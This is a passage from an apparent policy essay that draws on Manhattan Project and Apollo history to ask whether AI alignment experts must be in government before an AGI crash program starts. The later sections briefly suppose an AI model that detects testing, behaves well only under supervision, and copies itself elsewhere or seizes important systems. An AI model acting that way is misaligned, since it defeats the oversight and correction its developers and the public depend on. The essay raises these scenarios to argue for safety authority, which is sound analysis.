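Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist whose theories had shaped much of the field, had the best access of anyone who tried to change the main decisions. He escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and reached Los Alamos at the end of the year. The laboratory treated him as an elder statesman on technical questions, and he advised the group that designed the device for starting the chain reaction. But he worried most that the bomb would lead to an arms race with the Soviet Union. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviets about the project before the bomb was ready to use, and to open talks on international control.

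Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew both Bohr and Roosevelt, took Bohr's case to the president early in 1944. Churchill was impatient and dismissive when he saw Bohr on May 16. Roosevelt met Bohr for more than an hour on August 26, and Bohr left encouraged. The next month, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, he and Churchill agreed to keep the bomb secret from the Soviets and to have Bohr's activities investigated for leaks. Churchill also suggested to an adviser that Bohr should be locked up. Bush and others had to vouch for Bohr's loyalty.

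The next attempt came from scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, who had finished most of their work and had time to think about its consequences. Gosling traces the attempt to June 2, 1945, when Arthur Compton told the staff about the Interim Committee. James Franck, a German émigré who had won a Nobel Prize, chaired a group that included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. In their June 11 report, they argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control required. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many nations in a desert or on a barren island.

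When Franck joined the laboratory in 1942, he got Compton to promise that he could put his views on the bomb's use to officials at the highest level. Compton kept the promise in part. He and Franck took the report to Washington on June 12, 1945, but Stimson was not available, so they left it with an aide. Compton attached a note pointing out that Franck's group had not discussed the lives that using the bomb might save. Four days later, the scientific panel endorsed military use.

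Szilard had already tried to reach the President. On May 25, according to a Stanford University timeline, he took a letter of introduction from Einstein to the White House, but Truman's appointments secretary sent him to see Byrnes in South Carolina. The meeting went badly because Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, while Szilard thought it would start an arms race.

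In July Szilard wrote a petition to Truman. The final version, dated July 17, asked him not to use the bomb unless he had made the surrender terms public in detail and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibility before deciding. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed it. Szilard sent it through official channels, as the Army required. It went from Compton to Groves's deputy and then to Groves, who held it until August 1, after the order to drop the bomb had gone out on July 25. Stimson's office then filed the petition, and Truman never saw it.

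The signers did not speak for all their colleagues, so officials could fairly say that the experts disagreed. On July 12 the director of the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists. The largest group, 46 percent, wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Fifteen percent favored whatever use would be most effective militarily.

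Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British Mission, left the Manhattan Project. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project, Rotblat asked to go home. The intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of spying. Rotblat showed that its main claims were invented, but he had to promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving. He sailed on Christmas Eve, and the official reason was concern for his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

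In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. Rotblat remembered that colleagues who shared his doubts most often said they were staying to see whether their calculations were right. Some feared for their careers, and others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. His departure might have started an argument among them, but the order to keep quiet prevented that.

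### Whether earlier entry would have helped

Szilard's case counts against the idea that these attempts failed because the scientists came too late. He had worked on the chain reaction since 1939 and had helped interest Roosevelt in it. Rotblat had begun research on a bomb in England that same year. By the summer of 1945 Szilard had been involved for longer than Groves, Truman or almost any member of the Interim Committee, but his attempt still failed.

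A defender of early placement can answer that Szilard, though early to the subject, never held a government post with any authority. The Uranium Committee had limited his involvement, and Groves later tried to have him interned. Bush and Conant are a better test because they had been in charge of the research since 1940, belonged to the policy group from its first day, and could see Stimson when they needed to.

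On September 30, 1944, Bush and Conant sent Stimson a memorandum expressing views similar to Bohr's. They warned that the American lead would not last and proposed an international body through which countries would exchange scientific information. They also suggested demonstrating the bomb, either over enemy territory or in the United States, and then warning Japan to surrender. Stimson took the long-term danger seriously, but the government did not adopt the plan. By the following June, Bush and Conant had joined the rest of the committee in recommending that the United States use the bomb without warning.

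Ralph Bard, under secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, had second thoughts and wrote on June 27, 1945, that the United States should give Japan two or three days' warning before using the bomb. He too had no effect. On July 4, the Combined Policy Committee (1945), through which the United States, Britain and Canada coordinated the project, recorded British consent to the bomb's use.

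These cases suggest that politics mattered more than timing. The war with Japan was killing many people, the government had spent about $2 billion on the bomb, and Byrnes expected it to strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union. An earlier start would not have removed these pressures. But the evidence doesn't rule out that a determined opponent in Bush's position could have done more, because Bush and Conant never fought hard against using the bomb. They had worked for years to build it quickly, and officials might not have kept them in charge if they had had a different goal.

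Their ideas were better received after the war. In 1946 a committee that included Bush and Conant, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientific adviser, produced a plan for international control that became the basis of the American proposal to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it. A safety expert's advice on whether to deploy a system at all would be little use if it were heard only the year after the decision.

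### The route to the Moon

Apollo's most important technical dispute was about how to reach the Moon. The simplest method on paper was direct ascent, in which an enormous new rocket called Nova would send a whole spacecraft to the Moon's surface and back. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, two or more smaller rockets would carry the parts into Earth orbit, where they would meet and fuel up for the journey. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, a single Saturn V would send everything to the Moon. The main ship would stay in lunar orbit while a small lander took two astronauts to the surface and back.

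The last method saves weight because the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home stay in orbit instead of going down to the surface and up again. William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley laboratory, calculated in early 1960 that this could cut the total weight by half or more. But if the lander failed to meet the main ship, the crew would die a quarter of a million miles from help, and nobody had yet performed a rendezvous in space.

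John Houbolt, an engineer who had been at Langley since 1942, became the method's chief advocate. He was an insider, but not in the group responsible for crewed spaceflight, and for about two years he made no progress. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995) describes one committee after another turning him down. In June 1961 six men voted on the possible kinds of rendezvous, and none ranked his first. Houbolt was a member of the next committee, but its chairman would not let him discuss the method. That July, at a rehearsal for a conference, a senior Langley manager advised him to drop "all that nonsense".

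On November 15, 1961, Houbolt bypassed his superiors and sent a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's general manager. He complained that arbitrary rules had kept committees from considering the best option. Seamans passed the letter to Brainerd Holmes, the new head of human spaceflight. Holmes disliked Houbolt's breach of procedure but gave the question to his deputy, Joseph Shea, a systems engineer who arrived from General Motors in January 1962. Shea had no stake in any of the methods, and Houbolt's analysis impressed him.

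By then the engineers in Houston were changing their minds for their own reasons. They had been trying to work out how astronauts could see the ground while landing a tall spacecraft on its tail, and had considered porches, periscopes and television cameras. A separate lander would solve the problem. Houston's Robert Gilruth later said that NASA would have chosen the method without Houbolt's "somewhat frantic efforts". George Low, a senior NASA manager, thought it might not have, and Hansen largely agrees with Low. Houbolt's letter probably at least brought the decision forward, which mattered because the deadline was 1969.

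Houbolt was right about the method, but his critics had some good reasons for doubt, because he greatly underestimated how heavy the lander would be. According to *Contending Modes*, a NASA history of the dispute, the Langley group's smallest lander was an open platform for one astronaut that weighed 580 kilograms without fuel. Houston estimated that a fueled lander would weigh 9,000 kilograms, and a contractor, Chance Vought, estimated 13,600. The one that landed in 1969 weighed about 15,000.

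Wernher von Braun's center in Huntsville was the last to agree. It preferred Earth-orbit rendezvous, which needed more of its rockets. In May 1962 Shea told von Braun that lunar-orbit rendezvous looked best, and that Huntsville might work on a lunar base and a roving vehicle instead. On June 7, after his staff had argued for Earth orbit for six hours, von Braun endorsed lunar orbit. NASA later told the U.S. Congress, accurately, that its spaceflight managers had reached this view unanimously after a great deal of study, but the promise of other work had probably helped persuade Huntsville.

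Two latecomers to NASA helped Houbolt. Jim Chamberlin, one of the engineers NASA hired from Avro in Canada, was the first person in Gilruth's group to take a serious interest in his idea. Later Shea, who had been at NASA for only a few months, organized the comparison and the bargaining. Most of the resistance came from people who had been in government spaceflight from the beginning. But Houbolt also benefited from being an insider, because he could keep raising the idea in NASA's committees for two years, which Chance Vought's engineers could not do after describing much the same idea to Langley in early 1960.

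### The science adviser's objection

Jerome Wiesner, an electrical engineer from MIT, had been Kennedy's science adviser since January 1961, before the President committed the country to a Moon landing. He thought lunar-orbit rendezvous was too dangerous for the crew, and a panel of outside scientists supported him. They preferred Earth-orbit rendezvous or a direct flight with two astronauts instead of three.

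In early July 1962 Wiesner and his assistant Nicholas Golovin found a NASA table that gave the chosen method a higher probability of disaster than the alternatives. Shea replied that the figures contained an error. NASA argued against the alternatives because it expected them to take ten months longer and cost perhaps $3 billion more, according to *Chariots for Apollo*. James Webb, NASA's administrator, agreed to call the decision tentative and order more studies, but he would not let Wiesner's panel judge the result. He told Wiesner that NASA was "an operating agency" and could not submit its decisions to outsiders. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that Webb also refused Wiesner's request for the companies' full proposals for the lander because they contained commercial secrets.

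The quarrel became public on September 11, when Wiesner interrupted von Braun in front of Kennedy and a group of reporters in Huntsville. On the flight afterwards, the British prime minister's science adviser asked Kennedy who would win. According to *How do we go to the Moon?*, Kennedy said Wiesner would lose, because "Webb's got all the money, and Jerry's only got me." On October 24, Webb told Wiesner he could either take his objection to the President or drop it. Kennedy was in the middle of the Cuban missile crisis, and Wiesner dropped it. NASA announced the lander contract on November 7.

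Wiesner got involved early, held high rank and could speak to the President almost whenever he liked, but he won only four more months of study, and the plan did not change. He had a small staff, while Shea estimated that 700 people had spent a million hours on NASA's comparisons. He also opposed the method that seemed most likely to meet Kennedy's deadline. An alignment adviser in the White House could end up in the same position, able to make a project's leaders explain their decisions but without the data to check the explanations.

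All six landings that Apollo attempted with this method succeeded. But Wiesner never said the method was impossible, and six successes do not show that the risk was low.

### What academic scientists got from Apollo

Scientists had little to do with the decision to go to the Moon. Kennedy wanted to beat the Soviet Union, and in a recorded meeting in November 1962 he told Webb that this should come before NASA's other aims. Many academic scientists thought robots could do more research for less money.

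Once the Moon landings were certain, scientists gained considerable influence over what astronauts did there. At summer conferences from 1962 onward, they listed experiments to run and questions to investigate on the Moon. Geologists trained the crews to recognize and collect useful rocks, and scientific committees advised NASA on where to land. But NASA put engineering needs first whenever they conflicted with scientific ones. For Apollo 11, it replaced the full set of instruments with a smaller one to save time and work for the astronauts, who spent only about two and a half hours outside.

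Science took up a larger share of the missions as the landings became routine. On Apollo 17, in December 1972, the astronauts spent 22 hours outside, drove a rover and brought back about 110 kilograms of rock and soil, five times as much as the first crew to land. One of them was Harrison Schmitt, a geologist and the only professional scientist to walk on the Moon. NASA gave him the place under pressure from scientists, after budget cuts canceled the later flight he had expected to join. Latecomers could therefore change the program's content considerably, but mainly after it had met Kennedy's goal.

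### Date of entry, rank and access

| Person | Involved from | Wanted | Access to those deciding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard | 1939 | Public terms before using the bomb | Blocked in 1945 | Truman never saw the petition |
| Bush and Conant | 1940 | Demonstration and international control | Direct | Not adopted during the war |
| Von Neumann | Autumn 1943 | Larger charges for implosion | Direct | Adopted |
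| Bohr | End of 1943 | Early talks with the Soviets | Direct | Rejected |
| Byrnes | May 1945, on the committee | Prompt use without warning | Direct | Adopted |
| Houbolt | Before NASA opened | Lunar-orbit rendezvous | By letter, in 1961 | Adopted |
| Wiesner | January 1961 | A different route to the Moon | Direct | Rejected |

Neither date of entry nor rank separates those who succeeded from those who failed. Szilard had been involved the longest and achieved the least in 1945, while Byrnes prevailed within a month of joining. Houbolt, who succeeded, ranked far below Wiesner, who failed. Access to decision-makers seems to have been necessary, because nobody in the table succeeded without it, but Bohr spoke to both the President and the prime minister and still failed.

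Von Neumann, Byrnes and Houbolt, whose proposals succeeded, each offered leaders a faster way to reach a goal they already had. Szilard, Bohr, Bush and Conant, whose proposals failed, asked leaders to accept a delay or give up an advantage. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, and the people who chose to record them were mostly interested in dramatic disputes. But alignment experts would sometimes have to ask an AGI project to wait, and on this evidence such requests are the most likely to fail, no matter when the expert joined.

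The best remaining argument for early placement is that it can give experts access to decision-makers. Bush and Conant sat in the policy group of 1941 because they had organized war research the year before, and no physicist recruited in 1943 could have had their seats. But Byrnes and Wiesner had access because a president trusted them, and Bohr had it because he was famous and had a well-placed friend. Scarce experts can also bargain for influence when they join, as Bacher did over military control of Los Alamos. Franck asked only for a hearing, and the officials who received his report could ignore it.

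## When safety specialists joined, and what they could change

Alignment experts resemble the programs' few radiation and fire safety specialists more than they resemble most recruits. For these specialists, the time left before the danger begins matters more than the time since launch. For example, a radiation specialist who joins eight months after launch is in good time if the first reactor is still four months away.

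### Radiation safety from 1942

By 1942 doctors knew that radiation could kill. X-rays had injured many early users, and in the 1920s women who painted watch dials with radium had died after licking their brushes to a point. The physicists at Arthur Compton's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago knew this history, and their reactors would produce far more radioactive material than anyone had handled.

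That summer Compton set up a Health Division headed by Robert Stone, a radiologist (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Robert S. Stone*). At Berkeley, Stone and Paul Aebersold had treated cancer patients with neutrons from a cyclotron. The museum notes that some of those patients had painful side effects. Stone was therefore one of the few doctors anywhere who had seen what neutrons did to people.

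Within the division, the physicist Ernest Wollan assembled a group of eight, whose names are listed by the Health Physics Society (2024). ORAU's *It Belonged to Wollan* describes them as the first people to work full-time on radiation safety. They called themselves health physicists, a name meant to disguise their work, according to the National Park Service's *Health Physics*. One of them, Herbert Parker, came from medical physics in Seattle. Late recruitment clearly succeeded here. A few people with a closely related skill joined after the program had committed to making plutonium in reactors but before the first reactor ran in December 1942.

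They began with measurement, because they couldn't limit a dose without knowing its size. The pocket meters of the time were unreliable. In September 1942 Wollan and a colleague started work on a better method using photographic film, which darkens when radiation hits it and which workers could wear as a badge. Parker worked on a new unit, the rem, which measures the biological effect of radiation instead of its effect on air. Historians know of no one in the bomb program who died of radiation sickness before Japan surrendered in August 1945.

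The specialists had less success when safety conflicted with production. In 1944 Parker moved to Hanford, where chemists dissolved used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. This released radioactive iodine, which loses half its strength every eight days, so most of it would have decayed if the fuel had been left to stand for longer. In 1945 Hanford shortened the wait to get plutonium sooner. Later official estimates put that year's release at more than half a million curies, tens of thousands of times the iodine that escaped from the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979. Parker's staff measured iodine on nearby vegetation, but they did not yet understand how much children would take in through milk. The public learned the scale of the releases only in 1986.

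The Army also had its own medical chief from 1943, Stafford Warren, a radiologist from Rochester, New York. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, relations between Warren and Stone's division were strained, and Warren committed early to military expediency. He became General Groves's personal physician and one of his few confidants. That gave a safety specialist excellent access to the head of the program, but Groves might not have trusted a doctor who often asked him to slow down.

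Working inside the program could also lead safety specialists to put outsiders at risk to protect its workers. In August 1944 a vial burst in the face of Don Mastick, a young Los Alamos chemist, and he swallowed some plutonium. The laboratory's chief doctor, Louis Hempelmann, was so alarmed that he asked Oppenheimer for permission to study how the body handles the metal. According to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Community and Historical Society Discuss Sixth Episode of WGN's Manhattan*, this led to a program in which doctors injected 18 people with plutonium. Most were hospital patients who had not knowingly agreed to it.

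### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

A possible worldwide hazard came up in July 1942, when Oppenheimer's theorists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. Teller wanted to use a fission bomb to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy, and asked whether the bomb's heat might also fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If each fusion heated its surroundings enough to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the question seriously enough to travel to see Compton about it.

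Bethe soon concluded that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Konopinski and Teller wrote a report on the question in 1943, which historians have not found. In 1946, they and Cloyd Marvin wrote out a full argument. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein warns that the 1946 argument may not match the wartime reasoning exactly, though it is probably similar.

The argument compares energy gained with energy lost. A fire spreads only if the burning part heats its surroundings faster than it cools. In extremely hot air, colliding nitrogen nuclei would release energy, but much of it would pass to electrons, which would give it off as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy would escape instead of heating the surrounding air. The physicists calculated that the losses would exceed the gains at every temperature.

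They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the most dangerous case, that nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains, though at around 100 billion degrees they did so by a factor of only about 1.6. No planned bomb could produce that temperature over a large enough volume. The reaction would need a ball of air about 57 meters in radius, and heating it would take the energy from splitting every nucleus in about 1,500 metric tons of bomb material, while the first atomic bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

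The report still concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. Compton later reportedly said that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out that nothing in the 1946 analysis could produce such a figure. The physicists had argued that ignition was impossible, so the remaining risk was that their argument contained a mistake, and they could not calculate how likely that was.

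At the test site in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that Groves was annoyed at first but later decided the joke had calmed people. The flash lasted longer than James Conant expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a more thorough calculation, which ruled out ignition of the air or the oceans under any circumstances.

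The bomb's designers noticed the danger before Los Alamos existed and had the skills to investigate it, so nobody had to recruit a safety specialist. But they were judging their own project, and few outsiders could check their work. Before an underwater test in 1946, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, wrote to Bethe with a similar worry about the sea. Bridgman admitted to knowing little nuclear physics, but thought that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. The letter reached Groves but had no clear effect.

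### Uranium in the next room

People at the Oak Ridge plant lacked necessary knowledge that others in the program had. A chain reaction can start by accident if too much uranium-235 comes together. The Army officers at the plant knew roughly how much a bomb needed and thought smaller amounts were safe. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more easily, so a chain reaction can start in a solution with far less uranium than a bomb contains. Such a reaction could kill everyone nearby with a burst of radiation, though it would not destroy a city.

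Secrecy kept this from the people who handled the material. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman described how Los Alamos found out. Emilio Segrè, visiting Oak Ridge on other business, saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium nitrate dissolved in water. They planned to handle it the same way once it was enriched. Oppenheimer then had two groups of theorists calculate safe quantities, one for solutions and one for dry powder. Feynman ran the second group and went to Oak Ridge because the head of the first fell ill.

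Segrè had noticed a large number of boxes in one room. Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman* quotes Feynman as finding many more in the next room, against the other side of the same wall. Neutrons pass through walls, so two stores that were safe separately could be dangerous together. Officers did not want Feynman to explain this to the staff. On Oppenheimer's advice, he told them that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless he did, and they agreed. The engineers then redesigned parts of the plant.

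Feynman was at most 26 and had joined as a theorist. He succeeded because he knew the physics and had the backing of a laboratory that the Army could not do without. The equivalent of an alignment expert, working in a separate federal department, would have had neither Segrè's chance to see the container nor Oppenheimer's message to deliver. But Segrè's discovery was partly luck, and a program that relied on visitors to notice its hazards could easily have had a fatal accident first.

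### Two deaths at Los Alamos

The physicists who best understood chain reactions took some of the greatest risks with them. They brought pieces of plutonium almost to the critical point by hand to find out how much a bomb needed. Feynman compared such experiments to tickling the tail of a sleeping dragon.

On the evening of August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian broke the safety rules by working without another scientist present. He was stacking heavy metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to reflect neutrons back into it. His instruments showed that the last brick would start a chain reaction, and as he pulled it away he dropped it onto the stack. He knocked it off with his hand, but the radiation killed him 25 days later.

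The laboratory tightened its rules after his death but did not stop the experiments. On May 21, 1946, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues how to lower a hollow beryllium shell over the same ball of plutonium. He was using the blade of a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing, and the screwdriver slipped. Slotin pulled the shell away and probably saved the seven other people in the room, but he died nine days later. The laboratory then ended assembly by hand and built equipment that people could operate from about a quarter mile away.

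Los Alamos had employed specialists in radiation health since 1943, and Slotin was himself an expert on critical assemblies. The laboratory still needed either someone with the authority to stop a respected scientist from doing something dangerous or a machine that made the screwdriver unnecessary. The wartime deadline cannot explain Slotin's death, because the war had been over for months. He had done the experiment many times, and familiarity probably made it seem safer than it was.

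### Fallout from the first bomb test

The test on which Fermi took bets was code-named Trinity. When the planners chose a site in the New Mexico desert in 1944, they wanted isolation more because of secrecy and the blast than because of fallout, the radioactive dust that an explosion scatters downwind. In the spring of 1945, two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, calculated that the dust could be dangerous at a distance. Hirschfelder remembered that few people believed them. By then the site had been chosen, and the date would soon be set. President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam, and Groves wanted him to know beforehand whether the bomb worked.

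Warren and Hempelmann had only weeks to prepare. In May the laboratory had rehearsed the test by exploding 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material, which gave them some idea of how fallout would spread. They sent teams with instruments to the surrounding towns, and the Army kept a detachment of about 160 soldiers ready to evacuate residents. Groves approved these precautions reluctantly because he feared they would attract attention.

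On July 16 a storm delayed the explosion by an hour and a half, but Groves would not wait days for better weather. The cloud drifted northeast. Monitors measured very high radiation in a canyon about 20 miles away, and soon discovered a family living nearby whom the planners had missed. The specialists judged that the total dose would stay below their limit for evacuation, so they moved nobody. They also did not tell the residents what had fallen on them. Some cattle developed burns, and fallout that reached Indiana contaminated the cardboard in which Kodak packed its film.

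Five days later Warren advised Groves that any similar test should have at least 150 miles of empty land on every side. The next tests took place in the Pacific, where people also lived downwind. Warren could influence where the government tested later bombs, but not whether or when it tested the first. People in New Mexico became eligible for federal compensation only in 2025, eighty years after the first test.

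Fallout is a harder test of a program's concern for safety than radiation in its own laboratories, because a sick physicist would have delayed the work, while dust falling on a ranch had no effect on whether the bomb worked. Like the scientists who protested against using the bomb, the fallout specialists were asking the program's leaders to care about something other than its goal. The leaders gave them soldiers and instruments, which took little time, but did not move the test to a later date.

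### Known fire risks in Apollo

Apollo had plenty of people working on reliability before anyone died. Larry Miller, a reliability engineer at General Electric from 1964 to 1966, recalls in *Reliability Engineering at GE Apollo Support Department*, a memoir on IEEE's history site, that his last assignment was to look for anything that might delay the Moon launch beyond its planned period. That work was useful, but its purpose was to get the mission off on time. Robert Gilruth later admitted that his own center had few government staff skilled in reliability engineering.

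NASA had filled its spacecraft cabins with pure oxygen since the Mercury program. In orbit, the pressure was about five pounds per square inch, roughly a third of sea-level pressure, which made the cabin lighter and the equipment simpler. On the ground, crews tested the Apollo cabin at 16.7 pounds per square inch, partly to check for leaks. That gave a fire more than three times as much oxygen as in orbit and over five times as much as in ordinary air.

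Specialists had warned about this years earlier. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter from the history of Apollo's launch sites, describes two warnings from 1964. Emmanuel Roth, a doctor whom NASA had asked to review cabin atmospheres, wrote that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn violently in pure oxygen, and advised keeping combustible material out of the cabin. Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft, wrote in a technical journal that the danger was greatest on the launch pad. At least five oxygen fires broke out at military and industrial sites between 1964 and 1966.

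NASA nevertheless did not classify the test planned for January 27, 1967, as hazardous. It reserved that label for tests with fuel, explosives, high-pressure tanks or similar dangers, and the rocket under this spacecraft had no fuel. Without the label, the rules did not require rescue teams. The crew, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, were sealed behind a hatch that took at least 90 seconds to open.

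Soon after 6:31 p.m. the crew reported a fire, which had probably started at an electrical fault near the floor. Rising pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut and burst the cabin within about 15 seconds. All three men died from toxic gases. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), ground staff took almost five minutes to remove the hatch, and the first firemen arrived after about nine minutes.

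Overconfidence was the only explanation the committee could find for why hundreds of trained people had missed the danger. In testimony to the U.S. Senate, the astronaut Frank Borman pointed to more than 3,000 hours of testing in pure oxygen. Each successful hour had made the next seem safer, though none had shown what would happen if something caught fire. Designers also believed they had removed every possible spark, and had decided against a quick-opening hatch because it might open by accident in space. That was a reasonable trade-off between two dangers, but it depended on their belief that nothing could cause a spark.

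Thomas Baron, a North American quality inspector, had loudly accused the company of poor workmanship and ignoring test procedures. NASA sent an official to interview him and asked the company to investigate. The company fired Baron in early January. Its head of quality control reportedly agreed that most of the faults were real, but according to the launch-site history, none was serious enough to cause the disaster, and Baron had reported so many problems that colleagues had stopped taking him seriously. Alignment experts could have the same difficulty if they object to every new model, because a project's leaders may not recognize the objection that matters.

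### What NASA changed after the fire

NASA's inquiry was severe, although six of its eight members worked for the agency. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and found that the organizations responsible for safety had failed to notice. It also found poor wiring and 113 significant engineering orders that the company had not completed when it delivered the spacecraft. To check the board's account, engineers burned a full-scale copy of the cabin, and the fire closely matched the original.

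NASA replaced the hatch with one that opened outward in about three seconds, removed most combustible material, and after long testing switched to a mixture of 60 percent oxygen and 40 percent nitrogen on the launch pad. *Chariots for Apollo* records 38 fire tests in the first series alone. The next crewed flight took place in October 1968, about 20 months after the original launch date. Levine put the extra cost of the delay and redesign at $410 million, while the Senate committee put it at $472 million.

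James Webb, NASA's administrator, told the senators that some of these improvements relied on knowledge NASA had before the fire but could not use without disrupting the schedule. NASA did not need new experts to tell it how to build a safer cabin, but it decided that safety was worth a delay only after three men had died.

The agency also created a flight safety office, separate from the managers responsible for the schedule, with branches at the field centers. At the Kennedy Space Center, where the fire happened, staff now needed the office's approval for every change in test procedure. Safety officers there could already report directly to the center's director, but this had not been enough. The official reports he received in 1966 include nothing in writing from them.

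NASA chose an outsider, Jerome Lederer, to set up the new office. He had spent four decades on air safety. Bushnell (2007) reports in *Jerome F. Lederer* that he argued engineers should design safety into a product from the beginning, and that he rewarded people for admitting mistakes. Lederer arrived nine years after NASA opened, when the design of the rocket and spacecraft was largely complete. He could still improve how people reported and judged risks, but it was too late to apply his main principle to Apollo. The reforms also could not catch every fault. In 1970 an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 because its heater switches could not handle the voltage used on the launch pad, a mismatch that several reviews had missed since 1965.

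Congress added an outside panel. According to NASA's *Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (ASAP)*, the panel reviews plans, advises on hazards and safety standards, and now reports to Congress as well as to NASA's administrator. It cannot stop a launch. SpaceNews reported that all 11 of the panel's members and consultants resigned in 2003, after an investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia criticized NASA's safety oversight. Lederer had thought the moral pressure to improve safety was strongest after an accident but did not last long.

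### How far the comparison with alignment holds

Alignment is only partly like these cases. The most important differences are that specialists partly understood most of the earlier hazards beforehand, and that people could usually study a failure and try again.

| Hazard | Did anyone understand it beforehand? | Could people study it without a disaster? | Would it stop the program from reaching its goal? |
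|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation injuries to staff | Largely | Yes, by measuring small doses | Partly |
| Burning the atmosphere | Largely, from theory | Only by calculation | Yes |
| Chain reactions in storage | Yes, at Los Alamos | Yes, with small quantities | Partly |
| Fallout on nearby residents | Partly | Partly, with the TNT test | No |
| Fire in pure oxygen | Yes | Yes, in an empty cabin | Yes |
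| A misaligned AGI | Partly | Partly, with weaker models | Perhaps not until later |

Health physicists could start from decades of experience with X-rays and radium. Alignment researchers have experience with existing models, but an AGI might fail in ways that weaker systems do not. Unlike a fire, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested. The Apollo board examined the burned cabin while the rest of the program waited, but investigators of an AGI failure might get no second chance. If a misaligned AGI copied itself elsewhere or took control of important systems, nobody could pause the program and take the AGI apart.

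The calculation about the atmosphere is the closest match in this respect, since nobody would have survived to learn from a mistake. For the same reason, our survival is weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks. The physicists could rely on an argument because they knew the laws governing nuclei and could replace each unknown number with a pessimistic one. Alignment has no comparable theory, so researchers cannot yet calculate a model's most dangerous possible behavior and show that it falls short of a catastrophe.

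These differences don't make early government posts more useful, because an expert who arrives three years early still won't understand a hazard that nobody understands. The differences do make it more important that someone can delay the project before the first serious failure. In Apollo and at Los Alamos, safety staff gained most of their authority because people had died. The people who write an AGI project's founding rules would have to give safety staff that authority in advance. This supports the influence claim more strongly than anything in the recruitment of bomb designers, but it requires experts to be involved when officials write those rules, not necessarily to have been federal employees for years.

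### Alignment as part of making the system work

There is a good case against comparing alignment experts to health physicists. An AI that does not do what its developers intend is defective, like a rocket that flies in the wrong direction. A government that spent billions on AGI would want it to follow orders, so it would recruit alignment experts as eagerly as Oppenheimer recruited metallurgists. On this view, the relevant precedent is the ordinary recruitment of scientists after a program's launch.

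Some evidence suggests that people building a technology will address safety on their own when the project's success depends on it. AI companies already use techniques that came partly from alignment research to make their models follow instructions, because customers want that. The designers of the atomic bomb studied whether it could ignite the atmosphere, though no safety office had asked them to. The Apollo 204 Review Board treated spacecraft reliability as a requirement for both safety and mission success.

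But Apollo's managers had strong reasons to prevent a fire and still failed to, even though they employed many reliability engineers and had Roth's report. They had come to ignore the danger after hours of successful testing, and a shared interest in success did not make them look for it. Fallout and Hanford's iodine show a different weakness in relying on that shared interest, because those harms did not affect the bomb itself.

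Whether alignment experts must be in government beforehand probably depends on when misalignment would show. If a model ignores instructions during development, the project's leaders will notice and hire people to fix it, so the experts can join after the project has started. If the model follows instructions throughout testing and would stop only once it had more power or less supervision, the leaders will think it works. They might then have hundreds of people improving its obedience in tests and very few checking whether the tests predict its behavior under those conditions.

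## Other crash programs, including failures

The Manhattan Project, the Radiation Laboratory and Apollo are famous largely because they succeeded, so using them to estimate how often late recruitment works would introduce selection bias. Suppose a government had run 40 crash programs. Twenty had experts in post beforehand, and 10 of those succeeded. The other 20 recruited experts after launch. Three famous successes among the late recruiters would be consistent with 5 successes in that group, half the early group's rate, or with 15, a higher rate than the early group's. We would need to count the failures to know which is true.

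The wartime organizers also selected which projects to pursue. The economists Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, write that Vannevar Bush wanted only projects that could help win the current war. He put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets because it had a better chance of being ready in time. If organizers choose problems that newcomers can solve quickly, the record will overstate how quickly newcomers can solve problems in general. Gross and Sampat also warn that much of the history comes from participants who had policies to promote.

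A few failures and awkward cases can't establish a success rate either, but they can show whether programs with early experts sometimes fail and what else might have caused the result.

### Science in the First World War

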